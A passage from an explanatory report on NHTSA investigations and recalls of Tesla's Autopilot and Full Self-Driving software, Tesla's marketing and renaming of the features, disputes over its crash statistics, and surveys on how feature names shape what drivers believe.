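NHTSA opened the recall query on the day it closed the investigation. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, spread across all three groups. Those crashes can't show whether the remedy reduced the risk, because some would happen even if it worked, and the agency did not yet know how far the updated cars had driven. The agency's test result is more damaging, because with the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

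Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA, which had raised both problems before the recall, asked why Tesla had left the fixes out of it. A company that makes a change outside a recall does not have to tell owners that the change repairs a safety defect.

NHTSA was not known to have closed the query by December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it. The agency can take years to decide whether a recall was good enough, even one it obtained after two months of talks.

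### The argument over Tesla's posts

In the spring of 2024 Tesla offered owners a free trial of FSD and changed its label from "Beta" to "Supervised". On 5 April NHTSA asked for a briefing on both. Ten days later Tesla's representatives told the agency that the owner's manual, the car's screen and a YouTube video all instructed drivers to stay vigilant and in control. NHTSA's staff noted that the driver in the video kept his hands very close to the wheel.

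Meanwhile, Tesla was promoting a different kind of driver on X, Musk's social network. NHTSA objected to one post at the April meeting and discussed the subject with the company again on 9 May. On 14 May Gregory Magno, a division chief in the defects office, set out the complaint in an email listing seven posts. The agency later attached the email to its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

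| Tesla's post, 2024 | What the original post showed | What Tesla wrote | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | A car crossing a parking lot among pedestrians, the driver's hands off the wheel | "Navigating a parking lot & avoiding obstacles" | 87,300 |
| 4 April | A hands-off U-turn that the driver likened to a robotaxi's | The car "waits for pedestrians & dogs" | 76,600 |
| 11 April | A man who used FSD to travel 13 miles to hospital during a heart attack | FSD "helped owner get to the hospital" | 1.6 million |
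| 18 April | An argument that FSD could help ageing drivers who are losing confidence | Tesla wants FSD "to eventually enable anyone to go anywhere" | 830,000 |
| 26 April | A driver who did not know why the car was waiting at a green light until another vehicle sped past | The cameras are "never getting distracted or tired" | 16 million |
| 6 May | A 50-minute drive home from a sporting event | "$99 / month" | 4.8 million |
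| 7 May | A driver sitting back, who touched the wheel's controls only to answer a warning | FSD "can help reduce fatigue" | 50.3 million |

Under the video of the drive home, other users suggested that the software would help drinkers get home safely. Magno wrote that the posts conflicted with Tesla's instructions and might encourage people to see FSD as a chauffeur or a robotaxi. He called them "lost opportunities to temper enthusiasm for a new product".

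The difference in audience supports the complaint. The seven posts had about 73.7 million views between them, and the YouTube video had 212,500:

73,700,000 ÷ 212,500 ≈ 347

The ratio exaggerates the gap, because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, while a YouTube view normally requires someone to play the video. But far more people had probably come across the relaxed drivers than the careful one.

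Magno also objected to Tesla's website. On the order page, Tesla said that the car could "drive itself almost anywhere" and added that the features needed supervision. He found claims elsewhere without that warning. Tesla's chat assistant repeated the claim about trips needing no action from the driver, which California's DMV had challenged in 2022, and the Autopilot page still had the 2016 film.

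The email ended with a request for Tesla to "revisit its communications". It included no deadline or threat of a penalty, and Magno acknowledged that Tesla could communicate with the public as it wished. NHTSA publicly posted the letter, with the email attached, on 8 November 2024. It did not publish a reply from Tesla with them. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla was told to temper robotaxi fervor months before US probe* (2024) and ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* reported the correspondence that month.

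NHTSA brought the posts into a defect investigation by attaching the email to its letter. It asked Tesla how each of the car's warnings affected the confidence that the system conveyed to drivers, and in that question referred Tesla to the email. Tesla now faced fines if it did not answer, though not for the posts themselves.

Tesla kept the film, one of the items in the request, on its website for at least another 15 months.

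### FSD when the cameras can't see

NHTSA had sent that letter as part of an investigation it opened on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a person. The agency estimated that 2,410,002 cars had the software.

Without radar, a Tesla depends on cameras, which glare or dust can obscure. When Tesla removed radar, it added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether the software does this soon enough for the driver to react.

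In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA has so far found that FSD did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to the agency on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an improved warning system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents that NHTSA had counted by then. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data removed the glare problem. Nearly a year later, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the improved warning system or which cars had it.

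On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that the new investigation covers 3,203,754 cars. In its opening document, NHTSA (2026) emphasized the question of whether drivers get enough time to respond. As of December, no recall was known to have followed.

A software update may not be enough. An earlier warning could help a driver in slowly thickening fog, but sudden glare at highway speed may leave too little time for any warning. NHTSA has not said that the cars need another kind of sensor, but if it concluded that they did, the remedy would cost Tesla far more than a wireless update.

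### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD breaking traffic laws, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light.

Some of those cars had stopped completely at a red light, then moved off before it changed, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Other reports described cars crossing double yellow lines or turning into oncoming lanes. The agency is asking whether such moves come too suddenly for an attentive driver to prevent. A driver whose car has stopped correctly at a red light has little reason to expect it to pull away. This is harder for Tesla to defend than the Autopilot crashes, in which drivers often had five seconds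 or more to react.

Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since fixed the problem there. That fix does not show that the software recognises red lights reliably elsewhere. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December, asked about the role of map data, which might help explain why a fault recurs in one place. By then the agency had 62 complaints, up from 44.

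The new reports also included cars going straight from turn-only lanes, one of the four faults in the February 2023 recall. Tesla had rebuilt much of FSD around a neural network since then, so a correction to the older program may not have carried over. A recall fixes the software as it exists on one date, and Tesla releases new versions many times a year.

NHTSA was not known to have upgraded this investigation or obtained a recall by December 2026.

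### Robotaxis near schools

Tesla's robotaxis raise a different problem, because passengers aren't expected to correct the car's driving. In September 2026 federal officials began investigating the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026).

On 23 September, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate robotaxis exceeding the speed limit near schools, and supplied three links to videos. On 9 October, the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant the request. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis, four incidents and no crashes. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) called this review a probe. Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed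 in school zones* (2026) more accurately said that the agency was considering one.

### What the investigations changed

| Case | Cars | Crashes in NHTSA's file | Known position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD Beta and traffic laws | 362,758 | Tesla knew of no injuries or deaths | Recall of February 2023 |
| Autopilot and driver attention | 2,031,220 | 467, with 14 deaths | Recall of December 2023; remedy under review |
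| FSD in poor visibility | 3,203,754 | 9, with 1 death | Engineering analysis |
| FSD and traffic violations | 2,882,566 | 14, with 23 injuries, at the opening | Preliminary evaluation |
| Robotaxis in school zones | About 1,000 | None | Petition under review |

The two recalls changed how the cars drove and how they warned drivers, in far more cars than any buyers' lawsuit covered. But Tesla wrote both remedies itself and made an important part of the second optional. The Joppa fix suggests that the regulator's newer cases may be influencing the software before any recall, but Tesla can make that kind of change without telling owners that a defect existed.

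NHTSA had the least effect on Tesla's marketing. It criticised the name "Autopilot" in a closing report and Tesla's posts in an email, but neither document compelled the company to change its marketing. The criticism could still help authorities such as California's DMV, which had the power over advertising that NHTSA lacked. A federal finding that a name encourages misuse is useful evidence for a state that wants to restrict that name.

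### How safe is the software?

Tesla's main answer to safety complaints is that its customers crash less often with the software on. In its safety report for the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot technology and one for every 1.29 million without it. It put the American average at one for about every 670,000 miles. In November 2025 it began publishing a similar comparison for FSD, reporting about 5 million miles between major collisions with FSD and roughly 700,000 for American drivers in general.

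NHTSA had already identified a weakness in the Autopilot figures. Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tightener. The company's published rates typically count the same events. But only 18 per cent of crashes reported to police involve an airbag. Suppose a maker counted only airbag crashes for its own cars and every police-reported crash for everyone else's. Its cars would look safer by this factor even if they were no safer at all:

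1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6

By Tesla's figures, Autopilot users drove about 10.6 times as far between crashes as the average American driver. If the national average includes all police-reported crashes, dividing by 5.6 reduces that ratio to about 1.9. The right divisor is probably smaller than 5.6, because Tesla also counts crashes that set off only the belt tighteners. Autopilot users might still crash less often than average, but the difference would be much smaller than in Tesla's comparison.

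The remaining difference has other possible explanations. Drivers used Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and the average American car is older than a typical Tesla. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot controls for the cars' age but not for the type of road. The FSD figures also count miles in the software's favour when a driver brakes in time to prevent a collision, so a good record for supervised driving can't show how safely the car would drive alone.

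Crash counts can also make Tesla look worse than other makers. Tesla learns of many crashes through its cars' wireless connection, while most other makers wait for a customer to file a claim, so Tesla may report more crashes because it hears about more. NHTSA therefore studied the circumstances of individual crashes rather than relying on report counts alone. It concluded that the wireless reporting did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and other makers.

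In June 2026 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, received a letter about the dispute, published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Citing a Reuters investigation, the letter called the analysis behind Tesla's claims for FSD "weak and misleading". It also blamed gaps in the safety data that NHTSA collects. The agency has found such gaps itself. In the poor-visibility case, Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thought this might have led to under-reporting. Electrek reported in March that Tesla's crash reporting was the subject of a separate federal inquiry.

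Outsiders have even less information. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's data confirmed driver assistance was on when a Model 3 killed Stephen Field, aged 82, in Buena Vista, New Jersey. The record did not establish whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD. That November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found the same uncertainty in heavily redacted federal records.

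A fair comparison would need the miles driven with each system on each type of road, and every crash above the same severity threshold. NHTSA asked Tesla for some of this data in November 2024, including mileage by driving mode and the type of road at each poor-visibility crash. Tesla began answering on 18 December, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of those answers from the public.

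## How the American name and small print changed, and why

Tesla made only one of its American name changes under a stated threat. In December 2025 California's DMV gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its right to sell cars there for a month, and Tesla dropped the name. No known order required the other changes, though Tesla usually made them while a lawsuit or investigation was open. That timing is weak evidence that the proceedings caused the changes, because Tesla has faced at least one over its driver assistance almost continuously since 2021. It is more useful to ask which words Tesla removed, which it kept, and whether it had another good reason for the change.

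| Date | Before | After | Open proceedings | Did an authority require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | FSD sold on top of EAP | FSD includes EAP's features | Consumer groups' requests to the FTC | No |
| October 2020 | No street-driving software | Test version called "FSD Beta" | The same requests | No |
| 30 March 2024 | "FSD Beta" | "FSD (Supervised)" | DMV case; buyers' suit; NHTSA's Autopilot investigation | No |
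| Between April and December 2024 | "Full Self-Driving Capability" on the order page | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | DMV case; buyers' suit | No |
| August 2024 | Hardware Statement on the Autopilot page | Statement removed | Buyers' suit over that statement; DMV case | No |
| October 2025 | Wording that all cars had self-driving hardware | "Designed for autonomy" | Buyers' request to ban the hardware claim; DMV decision due | No |
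| January 2026 | Autopilot standard on new cars | Only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control standard | DMV's 60-day deadline | Threat of suspension, over the name only |
| After 14 February 2026 | $8,000 once or $99 a month | Monthly subscription only | DMV's deadline, on the same date | No |
| March 2026 | "Navigate on Autopilot"; "FSD Computer" | "Navigate on Autosteer"; "AI Computer" | Tesla's suit against the DMV | No |
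| April 2026 | "Autopilot" in the car's menu | "Self-Driving" | Tesla's suit against the DMV | No |

### From "Capability" to "Beta"

Tesla first sold the package as "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described journeys that the software could not yet make. *Ethical Implications* (2019), a paper that judges Autopilot by a professional code for software engineers, quotes the sales page from before the 2019 repackaging, where Tesla wrote that cars would handle roundabouts, traffic lights and streets without lane markings. Tesla added that it was "not possible to know exactly when" each function would arrive, because that depended on local regulators. The paper criticises Tesla for leaving out an instruction to keep hands on the wheel that it gave in the owner's manual and blog posts.

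When Tesla moved EAP's features into FSD in early 2019, new buyers immediately got working highway and parking features. A few months earlier, owners had settled their suit over late EAP features, but nothing on record connects the settlement to the repackaging. The move later helped Tesla when the Seoul court counted those features as part of what the company had delivered.

Tesla softened its promises unevenly. A member of the Tesla Motors Club forum, willow_hiller, pointed out that the milder language appeared only in the online order form. On the Autopilot page, Tesla still told customers that new cars came with the equipment they would eventually need to drive themselves "in almost all circumstances". The post is undated, so it can't establish when Tesla adopted that wording. "Almost all circumstances" is easier to defend than Musk's 2016 claim of Level 5 hardware, but Tesla was still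 telling customers that the car already contained the equipment.

From October 2020, Tesla called its street-driving software "FSD Beta", but it continued to sell the package as "Full Self-Driving Capability". Software companies use "beta" for a test version, so the word showed drivers that the program was unfinished and implied that a finished version would follow. It did not make clear who was responsible for the driving.

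### "Supervised" replaces "Beta"

Tesla released version 12.3.3 on 30 March 2024 under the name "FSD (Supervised)", with a free one-month trial, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla drops ‘Beta’ tag for Full Self-Driving software, launches ‘FSD (Supervised)’*. Tesla probably had different reasons for dropping "Beta" and adding "(Supervised)".

New software is a good explanation for why Tesla dropped "Beta". According to Drive Tesla Canada, Musk wrote on 27 June 2023 that "Version 12 won't be beta". That version replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with neural networks, programs that learn to drive from examples. Teslarati's *Tesla formally drops FSD "Beta" moniker, replaces it with FSD (Supervised)* quotes release notes that describe "a single end-to-end neural network" for city streets. The explanation isn't perfect, because the first few releases of version 12 still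 carried the old label. Stumpf (2024), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised*, wrote that Musk was keeping his promise "at least in name".

The cheaper subscription may have contributed to the name change. Tesla cut the monthly fee to $99 in April 2024, within weeks of the new name and the free trial, and a company looking for subscribers has a reason to stop calling its product a test version.

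Safety and the California case explain "(Supervised)" better than the software or the price does. Musk could have kept his promise by calling the product just "Full Self-Driving", and a reminder to watch the road does not help sell it. But Tesla was about to give the software to many drivers who had never used it, so it had a safety reason to put the warning in the name. It was also defending the California case, in which the DMV had added a charge four months earlier under the state's new law on naming Level 2 features. A name that includes the need for supervision is easier to defend under that law.

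The California DMV has never said that it ordered this change. In its February 2026 announcement, it wrote that Tesla "subsequently" stopped using "Full Self-Driving Capability", which gives the sequence but not the cause. NHTSA's request for a briefing can't have prompted the new name, because it came six days after Tesla released the update. Legal pressure is probably part of the reason for "(Supervised)", but no internal Tesla document confirming this has become public.

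Tesla renamed the package later than the software. Electrek has since dated the renaming of the whole product to March 2024, but its own article from later that year shows that customers were still ordering "Full Self-Driving Capability" after the software had become "(Supervised)". When Tesla changed the order page too, it qualified its disclaimer with the word "currently", which left open the possibility that the car would one day need no supervision. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Updates FSD Package, Can Now Only Buy FSD Supervised* noted that Tesla had not made the same change elsewhere on its site. It was also unclear whether people who had paid for "Capability" would get unsupervised driving if Tesla ever released it.

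Removing "Capability" from the name probably matters more legally than adding "(Supervised)". Tesla said in the DMV case that "Capability" was a promise about future updates, and the new order page no longer contained that promise.

### The hardware claim

Litigation explains the removal of the Hardware Statement in August 2024 better than it explains the other changes, although no court had ordered the removal. That month Tesla also deleted the blog post "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware". Taken alone, this deletion looks like routine cleanup, since Electrek found that every post from before 2019 had gone, including a harmless one about the efficiency of the company's first car. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk's first two "Master Plans" for the company had also disappeared, while the third, from 2023, was still there.

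Tesla was still using the Autopilot page to sell cars, so clearing out old posts doesn't explain why it edited that page. That May, Judge Lin had let LoSavio sue over the Hardware Statement, and in June, Claims Journal reported, Tesla had failed to get the DMV's case dismissed.

Tesla removed the statement that could cost it money in court but left the 2016 film of a Model X driving itself on the page for at least another year. Lin had not accepted the film as a basis for a fraud claim, so at that point it could not cost Tesla money in court, and NHTSA could not order its removal.

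Musk conceded in January 2025 that Hardware 3 cars would need new computers, so a less calculating explanation for the removal is that Tesla may already have known in August that the statement was untrue. But that knowledge would have made the lawsuit more urgent, since a company that keeps publishing a claim it knows to be false is easier to sue for fraud. Neither new software nor the subscription price can explain the removal.

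Tesla weakened its promises again in 2025. In September, Electrek's *Tesla changes meaning of ‘Full Self-Driving’, gives up on promise of autonomy* reported that, according to the small print, the package did not make the car autonomous or offer autonomy as a feature. On 22 October, Electrek (2025) reported that Tesla had replaced wording about self-driving hardware with the statement that all its cars were "designed for autonomy". Lin had certified the buyers' classes two months earlier, and LoSavio was asking for a ban on the hardware claim. Even if he had won, Tesla could have kept using the new phrase.

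"Designed for autonomy" is harder to disprove than the old claim. An engineer can test whether a computer is powerful enough for a task, but would be much less sure how to test what a car was designed for. The phrase still carries some legal risk, because a month later the California judge read a similar expression, that the system "is designed" to make trips without the driver's help, as a description of the car as it was.

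### The end of Autopilot and of the one-time price

In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. The DMV's threat is a convincing explanation for why Tesla dropped the name. The company had used it for more than a decade and defended it at a five-day hearing, then gave it up within weeks of the decision. Tesla later asked a court for the right to use the name again, which it would have had little reason to do if it had simply grown tired of the brand.

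That month Tesla also took Autosteer out of the standard equipment, leaving new customers with cruise control. A wish to sell subscriptions explains this change better than the DMV's decision does. The state had objected to a word used in California, and Tesla could have satisfied it by calling the same package "Autosteer and cruise control". Carscoops pointed out that rival makers include lane centring as standard, while Tesla's customers now had to pay $99 a month for it.

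AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* suggests that Tesla made the change in both countries because it expected other regulators to follow California. That is possible, but the site cites only unnamed officials for other states' interest. Tesla may instead have wanted to avoid selling one product range in California and another in the rest of North America. Existing owners kept their Autopilot software, so the change applied to later sales.

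Musk announced the end of the one-time price on 14 January 2026 and, as Bloomberg Law noted, gave no reason. The change took effect after 14 February, the day the DMV's 60 days ran out. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* argues that the matching dates were no coincidence. But they may have been a coincidence, because 14 February was also one month after the announcement, an ordinary notice period. The DMV had not objected to the one-time price.

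Musk's pay provides another possible motive. On 3 September 2025 Tesla granted him a share award, which Electrek valued at up to $1 trillion if he met all its targets. One target is 10 million active FSD subscriptions. With 1.74 million in October 2026, Tesla needs:

10,000,000 − 1,740,000 = 8,260,000 more

That is nearly five times the number it has. A low monthly fee and cars without standard lane-keeping should both help.

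The award did not exist in 2024, so it can't explain that year's changes. It is also a poor explanation for any change of name, because its terms, quoted by Electrek, define FSD as "an advanced driving system, regardless of the marketing name used", with "autonomous or similar functionality" in specified conditions. Musk would get the same credit for a subscriber whatever Tesla called the product. The supervised software could arguably meet that definition already, so the target does not depend on Tesla delivering what it promised in 2016.

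The pay target doesn't fully explain the end of one-time sales either. If the award uses Tesla's published count, which includes outright buyers, a customer who paid $8,000 would count toward Musk's target as much as a subscriber, and could not cancel. The target gives Tesla a clearer reason to offer FSD at a low starting price and make it hard to do without.

The freedom to change the price may have mattered more. Musk has said that the $99 fee will rise as the software improves. Subscribers will face those increases, which someone who paid $8,000 up front would have avoided. Ending the one-time price also removed a legal risk, since Tesla no longer takes thousands of dollars from people who expect the car to drive itself one day. All of these motives favored the change, and the public evidence can't show how much each one mattered.

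### "Self-Driving" in the menu

In March 2026 Tesla began renaming features in cars that customers already owned. "Navigate on Autopilot" became "Navigate on Autosteer", and the "FSD Computer" became the "AI Computer". In release notes quoted in EVXL's *Tesla Renames Navigate on Autopilot and FSD Computer in Software Update 2026.2.9* (2026), Tesla wrote that the change "only updates the name of certain features and text in your vehicle".

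By then the DMV had already cleared Tesla, and the department's order had covered marketing, so the company was going further than California required. Tesla also introduced the new names abroad. Destination Charged's *Software version 2026.8.6 formalizes Tesla’s retreat from the Autopilot name* (2026) reported that an update with these names, released from 2 April, was available in more than 90 countries and regions. But Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, a page for the United Arab Emirates, uses both of the old names.

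Tesla may have renamed the computer for reasons beyond tidying up its product names. The name "FSD Computer" suggested that the car had the computer needed for full self-driving, and seven weeks after the renaming became public, Musk told investors that Hardware 3 would never achieve this unsupervised. In EVXL's view, Tesla was preparing to retire the FSD brand, and EVXL predicted that it would disappear from consumer materials by the last quarter of 2026. In October 2026, Tesla was still reporting its subscriptions under the FSD name.

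In April Tesla mostly replaced the word "Autopilot" with "Self-Driving" in the car's menu. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* lists the change as part of version 14.3, which went only to cars with Hardware 4. ArenaEV took the change as a sign that Tesla wanted to be clear about what the car was meant to do.

Pressure from California does not explain this replacement for "Autopilot" well, because the judge had found "Autopilot" only ambiguous, and the new term is much closer to the name she had called false. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (2025), a law article, documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that the term correctly refers only to systems whose users do not need to pay attention. Even a menu heading could raise the same question again under California's law on naming Level 2 features. A commercial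 motive fits better, since Tesla had stopped selling Autopilot and wanted customers to subscribe to FSD, which the new menu advertises.

### What the changes do to older claims

The new name and small print limit new claims. Someone who subscribes today reads on Tesla's American page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Trial for New Owners* that the car uses "a suite of advanced driver assistance features" "under your supervision", and would struggle to argue that Tesla had promised a car that needs no driver. The 2024 name change doesn't alter what a customer read in 2017 or the terms of a contract signed in 2019.

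| Change | Effect on new customers' claims | Effect on earlier buyers' claims |
|---|---|---|
| "(Supervised)" replaces "Capability" | Much harder to claim a promise of unsupervised driving | None on what Tesla promised them |
| Hardware Statement removed | No claim based on reading it on the Autopilot page | Ended the class periods that Lin certified |
| Autopilot name dropped | No new claim over that name in current marketing | Suits over the old name can continue |
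| Subscription only | Losses limited to monthly fees | They keep the package they paid for |

The changes could still hurt earlier buyers who rely on the delayed discovery rule to extend the time limits. Tesla could argue that an owner should have become suspicious on 30 March 2024, when the word "Supervised" appeared on the car's screen. With the limits that applied to LoSavio's claims, that would give:

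shortest limit: March 2024 + 2 years = March 2026

longest limit: March 2024 + 4 years = March 2028

On that argument, the shortest period has already run out. An owner could reply that "Supervised" described the current release and left the old promise in place, especially as Musk kept forecasting unsupervised driving. Buyers also can't easily use the new name as an admission of guilt. Federal courts generally bar evidence of a later precaution, such as a new warning, as proof of earlier fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to add them.

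Some owners say that Tesla has changed their old paperwork too. Oliver Abcarius bought FSD for a 2018 Model 3 on 12 August 2019. In 2026, while preparing a refund claim, he found that the link to his agreement in his Tesla account led to an invalid page. His wife's purchase agreement, for a 2020 Model Y ordered with FSD, would not open either, but every document without FSD details opened. Electrek's *Tesla retroactively added ‘supervised’ to FSD contracts owners signed years ago* (2026) confirmed the problem with several other owners and called it possible destruction of evidence.

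The evidence that Tesla altered contracts is weaker than that headline suggests. According to Gizmodo, the word "Supervised" appeared in the title of Abcarius's document, but he could not open the file to see whether Tesla had changed its text. Owners would see the same thing if Tesla had renamed the product throughout its records and broken some links in the process. In any case, a new title could not change what he had agreed to.

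Losing access to the agreement is a problem, whatever the cause, because an owner without a copy may have trouble proving a claim like Marc Dobin's. The arbitrator who awarded Dobin $10,000 looked only at the contract. Tesla probably still has the original agreements, since it had kept dated versions of its payment page to use against the buyers who sued in 2022.

### Whether names change what drivers believe

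Researchers have found that people expect more from a system with a more ambitious name. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, analysed a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each driver heard two names, without the brand, chosen at random from five that car makers were using for Level 2 systems, and was asked which activities would be safe with each system on. "Autopilot" produced the most mistaken answers for every activity. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", against 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap with "Autopilot" on, twice the share for the other systems.

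Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla’s Autopilot feature were found to be especially common* quotes a statement in which Tesla objected that the respondents were not Tesla owners. This is a fair point about accidents, because owners can learn from the manual and from experience, but a weak one about advertising, which is aimed largely at people who do not yet own the product.

Surveys of owners have produced conflicting results. *Tesla to Germany* (Korosec, 2016) reports a survey of 675 German owners that Tesla published after officials criticised the name Autopilot. Tesla said that 98 per cent of them understood what Autopilot could and could not do. But the questions included whether owners knew the car's warnings, and a driver can know a warning and still ignore it. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey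 that asked about 200 regular users of each of three systems how they behaved. Forty-two per cent of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 53 per cent of Cadillac Super Cruise users and 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

A system's name only partly explains its users' complacency. In the telephone survey, the name "Super Cruise" misled fewer people than "Autopilot", yet Super Cruise users were the most complacent. Cadillac designed the system for hands-free driving, and its advertising showed drivers clapping along to a song. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex.

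An experiment gives better evidence about cause and about disclaimers. For the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness trained 90 drivers from the Washington, D.C., area to use the same system, Super Cruise, under one of two invented names. Half were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and got training material that stressed convenience and what the system could do. The rest were told it was called "DriveAssist" and got material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and contained all the important safety information.

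Members of the AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe that the car would respond to a construction worker standing in the road, although the training material stated that it would not. On a 31-mile highway drive, they spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to react when the system switched off unexpectedly. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive.

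Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, so the experiment can't show how much the name contributed. Greg Brannon of the American Automobile Association, who did not work on the study, told Fortune (2020) that a name that overstates a system "sets a context" in which drivers expect too much. The finding about the construction worker is more damaging for Tesla, which has long relied on its disclaimers, because many of those drivers believed the opposite of a correct warning they had received minutes earlier.

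Tesla's addition to the name, "(Supervised)", has been tested directly at least once. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026), a report by the polling company Ipsos, describes an online survey of 2,186 adults across the United Kingdom that Ipsos carried out for the British transport ministry in March 2025. Ipsos asked about each name separately.

| Answer | "Full Self-Driving" | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | "Autopilot" |
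|---|---|---|---|
| The driver needs to pay no attention | 12% | 4% | 7% |
| The driver needs to pay some attention | 32% | 39% | 35% |
| The driver needs to pay full attention (correct) | 33% | 36% | 35% |
| Don't know how much attention is needed | 23% | 21% | 23% |
| The driver can take their hands off the wheel | 32% | 22% | 35% |
| The driver can watch TV on a built-in screen | 18% | 13% | 15% |
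| The driver can use a hand-held phone | 18% | 12% | 15% |
| The driver can sleep or drink alcohol | 8% | 5% | 5% |

The extra word cut by two thirds the share of people who thought the car needed no attention. But most of them seem to have switched to another wrong answer, that a driver only has to be ready to take over in some situations. Ipsos counted 44 per cent of answers about attention as wrong both with and without the word. Someone who believes that some attention is enough may look away until the car alerts them to take over, which is roughly how a Level 3 system works. But FSD gave no useful warning in several of the crashes NHTSA is investigating.

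"Supervised" did better on specific activities. The share who thought they could take their hands off the wheel fell by ten percentage points, far more than the margin of error of about two points on each figure. People who had driven a car with some form of driver assistance were more often wrong about attention than those who had not. For the supervised name, 51 per cent of those with experience were wrong, compared with 37 per cent of those without. Experience therefore did not correct the mistake in the way Tesla's objection to the American survey suggests.

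The same people answered questions about both names, so they may have noticed the extra word more than a customer who sees only one name would. They were also British and saw no contract, manual or on-screen warning. A closer test would show American car buyers Tesla's real order page, with "Capability" in the name for one group and "(Supervised)" for the other, and ask both groups what they thought they were paying for.

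## Renaming in China and Europe

In 2026 Tesla began selling its software as "Tesla Assisted Driving", first in mainland China and then in Europe. American customers still subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In China and the European Union, officials can hold back a car or a new driving feature before customers get it, while American authorities mostly act afterwards. That probably explains much of the difference in names, although the markets and the software differ too.

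An authority that acts after a sale has to build a case while the company keeps selling. California's DMV took more than four years to rule against Tesla's product names. Where a feature needs approval before customers can use it, delay hurts the company, because it earns nothing from the feature in the meantime. An official who thinks the name is misleading doesn't have to prove that anyone misunderstood it. Objecting while the company waits for approval may be enough, since a new name costs far less than another year without sales.

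An authority's power to approve a feature gives it limited influence over the feature's name. Approval rules mostly concern how a vehicle behaves, so an authority may approve a feature without requiring a new name. Once the company has approval, it also has less reason to act on the authority's objections to the name.

### China's rules and Tesla's Chinese names

Car makers need approval from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to sell a new model there, and the ministry also oversees wireless software updates. At the end of February 2025, the ministry and the national market regulator told car makers not to mislead customers when naming and marketing driver-assistance features. A month later, three people died when their Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a concrete barrier seconds after the driver took over from its driver-assistance system.

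On 16 April 2025 the ministry summoned about 60 industry representatives. According to its public summary, it told companies to test their systems properly, explain the limits to customers and avoid exaggerated or false advertising. Reuters, which saw a record of the meeting, reported that the ministry more specifically told companies to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, and to stop testing unfinished features on customers through wireless updates. In August the two authorities published a draft notice that would bar any name implying that customers could treat driver assistance as automated driving.

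California's law on naming Level 2 features has much the same aim. But the Chinese ministry was addressing the whole industry at once, and every company present needed the ministry's approval for future cars and updates.

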